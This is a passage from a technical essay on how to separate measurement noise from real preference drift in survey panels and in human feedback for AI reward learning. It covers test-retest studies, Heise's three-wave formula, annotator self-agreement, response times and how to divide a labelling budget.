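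Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec describe a stranger case in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of several products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students in the top fifth of numbers offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet the students' prices were sensible relative to one another, and nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. (The effect may usually be smaller. Maniadis, Tufano and List found a much weaker one in 2014 when they repeated another of the paper's experiments, about annoying sounds.)

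How much an anchor distorts the results depends on whether it changes between questions. If every question comes with a new random number, the errors average out like other noise. If the number stays the same, as with a slider that always starts at 3 out of 5, all the answers shift in the same direction and the person looks very consistent. High test-retest agreement therefore doesn't show that r is the only error. Comparing replies in pairs offers some protection, because the anchors moved a student's prices up or down together and mostly preserved their order.

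Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) argue in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that people's first choices between lotteries may reflect mistakes rather than preferences. They therefore show people their initial choices and let them reconsider. This suggests that a learner collecting quick clicks may benefit more from one considered second answer than from several more first answers.

### Months and years apart

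Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Lost in State Space*, repeated a risk-aversion task with many of the participants in a Danish field experiment over a 17-month period. Individual attitudes varied somewhat, with no general tendency to rise or fall. The lack of a general trend is weak evidence of stability, because people who became bolder may have offset people who became more cautious. Attitudes also seemed to depend on personal finances. If so, a person's finances are part of the situation, not the preference, under the definition in the previous section.

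In *Risk Attitudes, Sample Selection and Attrition in a Longitudinal Field Experiment*, Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2019) tested 413 adults in Denmark in autumn 2009, about half of whom returned for a second wave. The correlation between individuals' risk aversion in the two waves was 0.36 when the researchers analysed the choices with expected utility theory, and 0.69 with rank-dependent utility, which also allows people to give too much or too little weight to some probabilities.

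Both analyses used the same people and the same choices, so nearly half of the apparent stability depended on which utility function the economists assumed. Reward models have the same weakness. If a user cares about tone but the model has features only for length and accuracy, the missing feature will make the user's picks look erratic.

Harrison and colleagues also found that who takes part affects the estimates. Even with the higher of two fees, only 24% of the people they invited came to the first wave. Without correcting for who joined and who stayed, their expected-utility analysis would have overstated the average Dane's risk aversion in that wave by a factor of about two. Users who keep rating replies for a year are probably a selected group too.

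*A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability* (Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues, 2024) combined 262 measures of discounting from 39 samples. It found an average test-retest correlation of 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.62 to 0.72, and the average level of discounting changed by only 0.05 standard deviations. Both figures are necessary because the correlation measures only whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If a recession made everyone more impatient by the same amount, the correlation would not fall.

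A correlation of 0.67 could come from noisy answers about stable tastes, from accurate answers about tastes that change quickly, or from anything in between. Comparing retests at two different gaps helps separate these explanations. *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments* cites retests by Kirby and colleagues with correlations of 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year. If drift shrinks the correlation by a constant percentage per week, extending the line back to a gap of zero gives 0.78. Noise would then account for 22% of the variance in answers, and a year of drift would lower the correlation by only about 9%. This is a rough guess, because two correlations this close together could easily differ by chance, but it does explain how Gelino and colleagues could find the highest reliability in retests within a month even if tastes change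 little.

Some studies find much less stability. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Their answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but the correlations over time between experimental measures of risk aversion were close to zero. Either their attitudes to risk changed completely, or the experiments mostly measured something other than risk aversion.

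### A model with separate terms for error and change

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, have by far the most data on this question: 358 measures of risk preference, taken from 579,114 respondents in 33 long-running panels. They fitted a model in which the correlation between two answers t years apart is

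correlation = rel × (1 − change × (1 − stabᵗ))

The first parameter, *rel*, is reliability, the share of variance between people that isn't random error. It equals the correlation we would get if we could ask people twice with no time in between. *Change* is the share of that reliable variance that comes from things that can change, and *stab* is how much of the changing part carries over from one year to the next.

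Suppose reliability is 0.61 and, for illustration, change is 0.4 and stab is 0.8. The correlation is then 0.56 after one year, 0.45 after five and 0.37 after twenty, where it levels off. The immediate drop from 1 to 0.61 is due to noise, and the slow decline afterwards is due to drift. If the total variance is 1, the r used earlier is 1 − rel, or 0.39, and q is rel × change × (1 − stab²), or 0.09 per year.

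This levelling off would not happen in the local-level model, where a preference wanders without limit and the correlation with a person's old answers eventually vanishes. In the model with levelling off, each person's preference has a permanent part and a temporary part that fades. If that is right, we should expect a user who has been picking long replies for a month to return some of the way towards their old habit, and answers from years ago always keep some value.

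Reliability depended heavily on how researchers measured risk preferences. Questions about willingness to take risks had a reliability of 0.61, and questions about how often people do risky things had 0.60. Behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon before it bursts, had only 0.25. Noise therefore accounts for three quarters of the variance in these tasks, which economists trust most because money is at stake. Reliability also varied by topic, at least for the frequency questions, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour. Measures with several items were considerably more reliable than single questions. If errors are independent, the average of about five behavioural tasks would be about as reliable as the self-reports.

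Reliability depends partly on how much people differ from one another, so the higher reliability of self-reports may only partly reflect people being steadier when they describe themselves than when they choose. On Agranov and Ortoleva's easy pairs, almost everybody chose the same lottery every time, so agreement was 99%, but the reliability of those pairs as a measure of individual differences would be close to zero. Self-reports could also be steady for a bad reason, such as people remembering how they like to see themselves. A learner that tracks one user needs r on that user's own scale, which can't be calculated from a published reliability without the spread between people.

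### Fifteen years of one Dutch survey

An estimate that maps almost directly onto q and r comes from Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, a working paper from the Melbourne Institute. It uses a yearly Dutch household survey in which people rate their agreement with statements such as "I want to be certain that my investments are safe". Six items measure aversion to financial risk (2,964 people) and ten measure patience (1,473 people). The model is the two-equation model from the first section, with a persistence parameter α and personal circumstances added to the equation for the preference:

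xₜ = α·xₜ₋₁ + (effects of age, income and so on) + wₜ

When α = 1 and personal circumstances have no effect, this is the local-level model. When α is slightly below 1, preferences drift back towards a typical level.

The correlation between one year's answers and the next was about 0.7 for risk aversion. If drift were the only reason it was below 1, the correlation would fall to 0.17 after five years. Salamanca removes the measurement error by using the answer from the year before last as an independent check on last year's, a method the next section explains. After this correction, nearly all of the apparent change from year to year turns out to be noise. Persistence rises to 0.966 for risk aversion and 0.985 for patience, and the five-year figure for risk aversion becomes 0.84.

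| | Risk aversion | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year correlation of answers | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Persistence of the preference, net of error | 0.966 | 0.985 |
| Noise variance r (total variance = 1) | 0.295 | 0.358 |
| Drift variance q per year | 0.048 | about 0 |

Salamanca's main conclusion is that patience is stable and risk aversion isn't, because α differs significantly from 1 only for risk aversion. This contrast looks fragile, since two further tests in the same paper, one of them based on how the variance of differences grows with the gap between measurements, reject stability for both. Treating α = 1 as stability is also odd, because every change in preference then lasts forever, and the preference is stable only if q is tiny. Salamanca acknowledges this and asks readers to judge α and q together.

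We shouldn't copy the zero for patience into a learner, which would then never follow any change. If the spread of patience across people stays constant over the years, a persistence of 0.985 requires a q of about 0.02. (The same calculation for risk aversion gives 0.047, almost exactly the estimate.)

These estimates depend on the sample and the method. When Salamanca split the sample into groups of people who had answered for the same number of years, estimates of q for risk aversion ranged from 0 to 0.19, while r varied much less in relative terms, from 0.15 to 0.32. Another check used only two years of data at a time and corrected for error by comparing two halves of the same questionnaire. There, q for risk aversion was 0.196, four times the main estimate, and persistence fell to 0.81. Salamanca suspects that people's mood on the day affected both halves alike. The correction removes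 only errors that the halves don't share, so it would count a bad mood as part of the preference and its disappearance by the following year as drift, which would raise q. The tired user who picks short replies all afternoon creates the same problem.

Slow drift still matters when a measurement is old enough. In a simulation with values like those for risk aversion, Salamanca used old measurements of people's preferences to predict their behaviour. Once the measurements were more than four years old, a researcher would have rejected the true relationship between preferences and behaviour.

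### Absent opinions or bad questions

Political scientists have argued about unstable answers for even longer. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse analysed a panel of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, when ten would have done so by chance. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, answers four years apart were about as closely related as answers two years apart. Real changes of opinion would have accumulated, making the answers four years apart less closely related. Converse concluded that a minority held a fixed opinion on this question and that the rest had none and answered as if flipping a coin.

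Christopher Achen disagreed in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). Using the same panel, he treated each answer as a true opinion plus an error, and estimated that the true opinions were very stable. If people without opinions had caused the instability, it should have been concentrated among those with little education or interest in politics. He found that such characteristics explained little of it, and blamed vague questions instead.

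Neither of them thought there was much drift. They disagreed about where the noise came from, and the dispute was hard to settle because both explanations could fit the same data. Agreement of 65% between two interviews could mean that 30% of people have a fixed opinion and 70% flip a coin. It could also mean that everyone has an opinion and gives the wrong answer 23% of the time. In both cases, 47.5% of people will give the same answer in all three interviews. Nobody had data from ten interviews, which would have made the difference obvious, since 30% of people would give the same answer every time in the first case and 8% in the second.

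In reward learning, the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If Achen is right, more answers from the same people will eventually reveal what each of them wants, and clearer questions will reduce the number of answers needed. If Converse is right, averaging can't recover an opinion from someone who has none, so a learner should give each annotator their own noise variance and let people say they have no preference.

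The lottery experiments seem to fit neither account perfectly. Most of Agranov and Ortoleva's students were almost perfectly consistent on easy pairs and inconsistent on hard ones, so they didn't divide into consistent people and coin flippers. This favours Achen's view that instability comes from the question as much as from the person. But the hard pairs stated every prize exactly, so vagueness wasn't the problem. Zaller and Feldman offered an intermediate account in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), in which people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. That would make many survey answers constructed preferences, with a stable average and a lot of scatter around it.

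### Whether a depression changes what people want

*Depression Babies* (Malmendier and Nagel, 2011) reports the best-known candidate for a lasting change in preferences. In American surveys from 1960 to 2007, people who had lived through low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks, were less likely to own stocks, and put a smaller share of their money into stocks if they owned any. Recent returns had the strongest influence, but returns from decades earlier still had some. The comparisons controlled for age, survey year and household characteristics such as wealth.

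This may not be drift in the sense used here, because the same people were also more pessimistic about future returns. Someone who avoids stocks because they expect them to do badly may have the same taste for risk as someone who buys them. The earlier definition requires comparing the two under the same beliefs, but survey questions about taking risks in the hope of higher returns don't hold those beliefs fixed. In a parallel case, Krupka and Stephens's measures of discounting moved with the economy, and Salamanca takes this to mean that they probably captured the interest rates people faced rather than their patience.

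The surveys also questioned mostly different people each time, so they show differences between generations with different histories rather than changes in individuals. Other studies followed the same people over time, including one by Hanaoka and colleagues, cited by Salamanca, that found persistent changes in risk preferences after the 2011 earthquake in Japan. A change in expected stock returns is a less obvious explanation for that result. *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* (Schildberg-Hörisch, 2018) combines such findings and concludes that risk preferences are moderately stable but shift with age, with economic crises and natural disasters, and temporarily with stress and emotions.

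Large differences between generations are compatible with the small q in the Dutch data. With a persistence of 0.966 per year, the correlation between a person's present and past risk aversion falls to 0.25 over forty years but is still 0.99 after three months. This kind of drift matters for a pension fund, but a chat assistant can mostly ignore it unless something drastic happens to the user.

### From the panels to starting values

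The ratio q/r has no units, so we can carry it over from a survey to a learner more easily than either variance. For a learner that asks one question a week, we divide the yearly drift by 52 before computing the ratio, then use the formula from the first section to find the steady gain.

| Measure | r | q per year | q/r per year | q/r per week | Gain for a weekly question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
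| Patience, assuming constant spread | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Risk aversion, main estimate | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Discounting, retests at five weeks and a year | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Risk aversion, from halves of one questionnaire | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

By these figures, the first section's discount of 0.95 (a gain of 0.05) would have been a decent guess for reward learning with one question a week.

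The gains are probably too high for single clicks. The Dutch figures for risk aversion come from the sum of six answers, and if the items have independent errors, one item has about six times the noise relative to the preference. The weekly gain for risk aversion then falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. But r should be much smaller when one reply is clearly better, and the 99% and 70% agreement in the lottery experiment suggest how much r can vary. A reasonable design would start with a low q/r, treat it as very uncertain, and let r vary with the question and the person.

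The value of q is the one most likely to be wrong for a chat assistant. Risk aversion and patience are broad traits, and surveys ask about them in general terms, but someone may want long replies only while writing a particular report. The *HorizonBench* survey may be a better guide to such tastes than the data from Dutch investors, although it couldn't separate drift from noise.

Even within economics, lottery choices predict other choices poorly. Across all the measures that Bagaïni and colleagues collected, the average correlation between two measures of risk preference was only 0.17. Between behavioural tasks and reports of how often people take real risks, it was 0.02. Reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in these correlations, so unreliable measures weren't the main reason they were low. Covering the same area of life and using the same kind of question raised the correlation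 between two measures much more than reliability did. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found the same pattern with highly stable tasks. People's results matched their financial decisions but were only weakly related to their decisions in other important areas. So a learner could estimate r very accurately for one kind of question and still predict answers to another kind poorly.

A lottery question states everything that matters about both options in a few numbers, but people judging an AI system's output have to find what matters themselves. Someone comparing two long answers to a medical question has to read them, notice what is missing and perhaps spot an error, and can fail at any of these while their preferences stay fixed. The noise in such judgements has to be measured directly, by showing people the same answers again.

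## Asking the same question again to measure the noise

Annotators who compare AI replies rarely see the same comparison twice, so most preference datasets contain no direct evidence of how consistent the annotators are. To measure the noise variance r, a developer has to find accidental repeats in existing data or pay for deliberate ones.

### Accidental repeats in two datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases in which one person rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful requests to an AI system are, also out of 100. Two ratings counted as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

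| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Share of inconsistent pairs for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in points | 23.7 | 16.3 |

We can't read these percentages as rates of noise. In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the person was scoring a different reply to the same prompt, and that reply may have been better or worse. The PRISM column also seems to combine two sets of pairs. If only 20% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by about 60 points on average to produce the overall average of 23.7. In an appendix, 55% of 43,933 similar pairs are inconsistent, which fits that average much better. The 55% rate is nearly the same for identical and loosely related prompts, as we would expect if most of the differences came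 from the replies.

PluriHarms has no exact repeats. Its 673 observations come from seven pairs of similar prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the pairs differ in harmfulness. On the three pairs that ask for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. The first wording scored 15 points higher on average across all annotators, so part of the difference is a bias that repeating the question would not remove.

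The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which someone scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand. They call an answer from someone who has no opinion to report a "non-attitude", which was Converse's explanation for unstable survey answers.

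| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

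Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about that kind of exchange. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They take this strong link between content and category as support for their scheme, but the link largely results from their method, since they looked at the content when they chose the category. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference.

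The scheme has no category for a change of mind, so we can't use it to measure how much of the disagreement was drift. We can't use it to estimate the rate of noise either, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their large differences. The 57% is a share of large disagreements, and a rate would also require counting the identical repeats that received similar scores.

One could object that all this calls only for a better noise model, with a separate r for each annotator and question. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the categories need different treatment, because a learner should exclude non-attitudes, whereas constructed preferences call for better questions. The objection seems fairly strong for non-attitudes, since a Bradley-Terry model fitted to coin flips will estimate a reward difference near zero, leaving them little influence on the learned reward. It is weaker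 for the reactor prompts, where the wording moved ratings in one direction.

### Harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. They grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied across random groups of prompts. A ratio near 1 means the theme made almost no difference. People with ratios above the median gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65.

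An annotator can have a high ratio and still be consistent. Suppose a theme contains two dangerous requests and three harmless ones. One annotator judges by topic and gives all five a 90. Another reads each request and gives 90, 90, 10, 10 and 10. The second annotator has far more variance within the theme and a lower average, so filtering by the ratio would remove the more careful annotator. Such differences could produce the negative correlation even if nobody's answers were noisy.

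The flips come from simulated votes by five annotators at a time. According to an appendix, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the low-ratio half of annotators voted, and on 11 when only the high-ratio half did. A random half would also flip some close verdicts, so we would need to compare against one to know how many flips the ratio explains. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by this ratio would improve a reward model.

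They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio. About half of the remaining variance was between harm themes, and only 11% was between annotators. This resembles the lottery experiments, in which consistency depended heavily on the question, although the ratio is at best an indirect measure of noise.

### The same choice three days later

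*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two replies to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which the model wrote with access to personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

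To interpret the 68%, suppose a person's tastes are fixed and they pick the reply they like more with probability p each time. They give the same answer twice if they pick their favourite both times or the other reply both times:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The result is therefore what we would expect from people whose tastes didn't change and who picked the reply they liked less one time in five. We can calculate p from agreement using p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

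But the participants may also have changed their minds. If each preference reverses between the two sessions with probability d, then

agreement = (1 − d)(p² + (1 − p)²) + d × 2p(1 − p)

and many combinations of noise and change give the same 68%:

| Chance of picking the favourite (p) | Preferences that reversed in three days (d) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 68% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 68% |
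| 1.0 | 32% | 68% |

We can't tell from a retest at a single gap which row is right. We can't rule out a version of Converse's explanation either, since firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and coin flips in the other 64% would also give 68%.

The estimate is also imprecise. Even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval for agreement would be about 57% to 79%, which corresponds to p between 0.69 and 0.88. The comparisons came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is larger. The difference between "much better" and "slightly better" could be due to chance.

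Ties can also inflate the estimate of noise. Participants could answer "about the same", and a tie on the second occasion counted as disagreement. In the study's main data, 18% of judgments were ties. If the same share of repeats were ties, participants would have preferred the same reply in about 83% of the comparisons where they had a preference both times. That corresponds to p = 0.91, so the rate of mistaken picks would be 9% instead of 20%.

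Even a rough estimate of self-agreement helps in interpreting other agreement rates. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time. Two people with identical preferences who each pick their preferred answer 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time, so 70% agreement needn't mean that the annotators wanted anything different from the experts.

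Low self-agreement also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices in which people called one reply much better. If noise alone explains why people agreed with themselves on only 73.9% of those choices, p is about 0.85, and even a model that knew everyone's tastes perfectly would score only about 85%.

### Repeats at several gaps

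As with the discounting retests, a second gap helps to separate noise from change. Suppose people agree with themselves 82% of the time when a comparison reappears in the same session, and 68% of the time after three days. If no preferences change within a session, the 82% gives p = 0.9. The share of preferences that reversed over the three days is then

d = (0.82 − 0.68) / (2 × 0.82 − 1) = 22%

For numerical ratings, the average squared difference between answers k steps apart is 2r + kq, as shown in the first section. Repeats within the same session give 2r, and repeats further apart show how much drift adds. Repeating exactly the same question helps because any effect specific to that pair of replies cancels when we subtract one answer from the other.

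*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has data for the same-session half of this calculation. Eight annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI replies on a five-point scale. Each saw three pairs a second time, with at least 12 other items in between. Their overall ratings were the same in 16 of the 24 repeats and differed by one point in the other eight. The average squared difference is 8/24, or 0.33, and r is half of that, 0.17, so a rating typically differs from the annotator's own average by about 0.4 points.

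Annotators disagreed with each other much more than with their own earlier ratings. Overall ratings from different annotators were more than one point apart in 22% of comparisons, which never happened when one person repeated a rating. The annotators were judging similarity, but the same contrast probably exists for preferences, where people have more reason to differ. A developer who estimates r from disagreement between annotators will count differences in taste as noise.

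*Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that scores annotators on a weighted mix of agreement with themselves and agreement with others. Both parts are informative when the questions have correct answers. For preferences, it would be safer to put all the weight on self-agreement, because counting agreement with others will make people with unusual tastes seem unreliable.

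Same-session repeats can miss errors that last for hours, like those of the user who is tired all afternoon. Adding a repeat on the next day helps. In this invented example, q is 0.02 per day:

| Gap | Average squared difference | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | 1.4 | Slips: 2 × 0.7 |
| Next day | 2.0 | Slips and moods: 2 × (0.7 + 0.3) |
| 90 days | 3.8 | Slips, moods and drift: 2.0 + 90 × 0.02 |

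Without the next-day repeat, we would attribute the whole rise from 1.4 to 3.8 to drift and estimate q at 0.027, a third too high. Another repeat between the next day and the 90th would help show whether the differences keep growing linearly. If they level off, as they did for risk preferences in the long-running panels, the local-level model is wrong for long gaps.

### Three occasions and Heise's formula

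When many people have answered the same question on three occasions, we can separate noise from change without any same-session repeats. The sociologist David Heise published the method in 1969. Let r₁₂ be the correlation between answers on the first and second occasions, and so on. (These correlations have nothing to do with the noise variance r.) If reliability is the share of variance that isn't noise, and stability is the correlation between people's true preferences on two occasions, then

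r₁₂ = reliability × stability₁₂

r₂₃ = reliability × stability₂₃

r₁₃ = reliability × stability₁₂ × stability₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between consecutive occasions and 0.54 between the first and third. Reliability is 0.36 / 0.54 = 0.67, and stability is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9 per interval. If answers contained no noise, the correlation between the first and third occasions would be 0.36, and if nobody had changed, it would be 0.6. With a total variance of 1, the noise variance is 0.33, and the drift variance is 0.67 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.13 per interval. R Documentation's *heise* page describes a function that computes the reliability and stabilities.

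Salamanca's correction for the Dutch survey works the same way. Error in last year's answer makes it a poor predictor of this year's. The answer from two years ago is related to last year's preference but not to last year's error. Dividing the correlation between answers two years apart by the correlation between answers one year apart therefore cancels the reliability and leaves the persistence of the preference, which is 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9 in the example. Salamanca's persistence of 0.966 for risk aversion implies that the two-year correlation was only about 3% lower than the one-year correlation.

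The formula assumes that reliability is the same on all three occasions, that errors on different occasions are unrelated, and that a person's next preference depends only on their current one. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* points out that such estimates can vary a lot from sample to sample, especially when stability is low, and that even minor violations of the last assumption can greatly bias them.

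Both problems are easy to reproduce. With 100 people, an r₁₃ of 0.54 has a standard error of about 0.07. If the other two correlations stayed the same, the estimated reliability would be 0.77 with r₁₃ one standard error lower, at 0.47, and 0.59 with it one standard error higher, at 0.61.

The formula underestimates reliability when part of a preference is short-lived, because it counts some of that part as noise. Suppose the true reliability is 0.61, with 60% of each preference permanent and the rest fading so quickly that only 30% of it remains after one interval. The correlations are then 0.44 across one interval and 0.39 across two, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.50. A user who wants long replies while writing a report has a short-lived preference like this, so the occasions should be close enough together that the preference lasts through all of them.

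### Remembered answers

Retests also measure noise accurately only if people judge the question afresh. Someone who remembers their earlier answer may repeat it, which makes the noise look too small. If participants with p = 0.8 repeat half of their answers from memory, agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 84%. The formula for fixed tastes then gives p = 0.91, so mistakes seem to happen 9% of the time instead of 20%.

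Fading memory also creates false drift. Suppose that three months later these participants have forgotten all their earlier answers but their tastes haven't changed. Their agreement falls from 84% to 68%, and the two-gap calculation would show 24% of their preferences as reversed. Fading memory may also explain why the participants in Spicer and colleagues' lottery experiment agreed with themselves less when the rounds were further apart.

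Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat, and asking the two in different sessions where possible. A designer can check whether this gap is long enough by varying the number of items in between. If agreement falls steeply over the first few items and then levels off within the same session, memory of the earlier answer is a more likely cause than preference drift.

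Rewording the question would also make it harder to recognise, but the reactor prompts show that a new wording can change the answer. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that retests take time and money, and proposes checking whether choices are transitive instead. Someone who picks A over B and B over C should not pick C over A. If a person has a fixed ranking and picks the better option with probability p in each comparison, the chance of such a cycle is p(1 − p), or 16% for p = 0.8.

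Nobody can answer these questions from memory, because all three are new. However, someone who answers by flipping a coin would produce a cycle only 25% of the time, but would contradict themselves on 50% of repeated questions, so measuring p this way takes many triples. Some cycles may also reflect real preferences, for instance if a user cares most about length in one pair and accuracy in another.

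People can also get better at the task between two tests. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) compared the labels each annotator gave the same texts before and after the main round of work. Low agreement between the two sets could come from noise or learning.

Repeating questions within both the early and the late session would help to distinguish more careful answers from a changed standard. Suppose people choosing between two labels agree with themselves 70% of the time within the early session and 85% within the late one. By the formula, their p rose from 0.82 to 0.92. If they became more careful but kept the same standard, their early and late answers should agree 76% of the time. Agreement well below 76% would suggest that their standard had changed too.

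### Swapped positions and anchor questions

A user who has no preference and always picks the reply on the left will agree with themselves 100% of the time if repeats show the replies in the same positions, and 0% if repeats swap them. A random selection of repeats should therefore swap the positions. Comparing agreement on swapped and unswapped repeats then shows how much of the apparent consistency comes from a habit of clicking on one side. The similarity study reversed the positions in all of its repeats, so its r includes any effect of position, but we can't tell how large that effect was.

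Swapping doesn't help when someone's rating scale shifts over months. For that, a designer can include anchor questions, which ask people to rate things they are very unlikely to change their minds about. A reply that merely repeats the prompt could serve as a low-quality anchor, and a short, correct answer to a factual question as a high-quality one. Suppose a user's average rating of long replies falls from 5.5 to 4.2 over six months, while their ratings of both anchors fall by 0.8. Then 0.8 points of the 1.3-point drop come from the shift in scale, and only 0.5 points remain as a possible change in taste.

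Two anchors are necessary because the spread of ratings can change too. If the good anchor falls from 6 to 5.5 and the bad one rises from 2 to 2.5, the spread has shrunk by a quarter. Neither anchor's rating should depend on the preference we want to track, so a long, good answer would be a poor anchor for a user whose taste in length may be changing.

Questions with obvious answers are also common as attention checks, but they are little help in estimating r. In the similarity study, annotators rating overall similarity gave pairs of identical replies the top rating in all 16 cases, but the same people changed their rating on a third of the ordinary repeats. Attention checks identify people who aren't reading, but most of the noise comes from questions that attentive annotators find hard to judge.

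### What response times add

A platform can record how long people take to answer without asking them anything extra. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that these response times can reveal which option someone prefers even when we know nothing about the shape of the noise. Choices alone can't reveal this without an assumption about the noise. Suppose a user likes the short reply better by 1 unit in 80 of 100 comparisons, and the long one better by 5 units in the other 20. The user picks short replies 80% of the time but likes long replies better by 0.2 units on average. The Bradley-Terry model excludes this case by assuming that the noise is symmetric.

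People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other, so in this example the 20 picks of the long reply should be the quick ones. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a test. Let p be the share of picks that go to x, and let Fₓ(t) and F_y(t) be the shares of the picks of x and of y that the person makes within t seconds. If

F_y(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × Fₓ(t) for every t

then the person likes x at least as much as y on average, whatever the shape of the noise. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler reading: wherever we stop the clock, the person must have made at least as many picks of x as of y. The user in the example fails this test. If the long picks take two seconds and the short ones five, then after three seconds the count is 20 to 0 in favour of long replies.

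Data from a Bradley-Terry model always pass the test if smaller differences take longer to decide. A clear failure therefore suggests that the noise isn't symmetric or that the timing assumption is wrong.

With symmetric noise, response times can also rank options that the person has never compared directly. If someone picks z over x slowly and z over y quickly, then z is probably only a little better than x and much better than y, so they probably prefer x to y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the response times to compare are those at the (1 − p)/p percentile, where p is the fraction of the time that the winning option is chosen. For an option chosen 80% of the time, this is the 25th percentile.

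The timing assumption is less reliable for AI replies than for simple laboratory choices. Long replies take longer to read whatever the user thinks of them. A careless click is quick even though it reflects no strong preference, and a remembered answer is quick too. A designer could reduce these problems by comparing response times only between pairs of similar length and excluding answers that came faster than anyone could read the replies.

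Response times still can't replace repeating a question after different lengths of time. The theory allows a person's momentary liking for an option to vary because of misperception or a passing change in taste, and it treats both the same way. A slow answer suggests that the user was close to indifferent, which is a reason to give it less weight, but it doesn't show whether the user has been moving towards indifference for months.

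### Dividing a labelling budget

Every repeat uses a label that could have gone to a new comparison. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items for routine work. In their example, a project that spends $5,000 on 10,000 annotations adds 500 repeats for $250. If the budget is fixed and the repeats replace 5% of the new comparisons, the standard errors of the reward estimates grow by about 2.6%, which seems a small loss of precision in exchange for knowing r.

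They also say that 15 to 20 repeats per person are enough to estimate individual consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. If someone's true agreement is 80%, the 95% interval from 20 repeats runs from about 62% to 98%, so p could be between 0.75 and 0.99. This is enough to identify many of the people who answer at random, but not to estimate each annotator's r accurately. People do differ in consistency, though. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) reports that when people rated the same film trailers several times, 35% always gave the same rating, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. A sensible compromise is to estimate r for the whole group, then adjust it gradually for each person based on their repeats.

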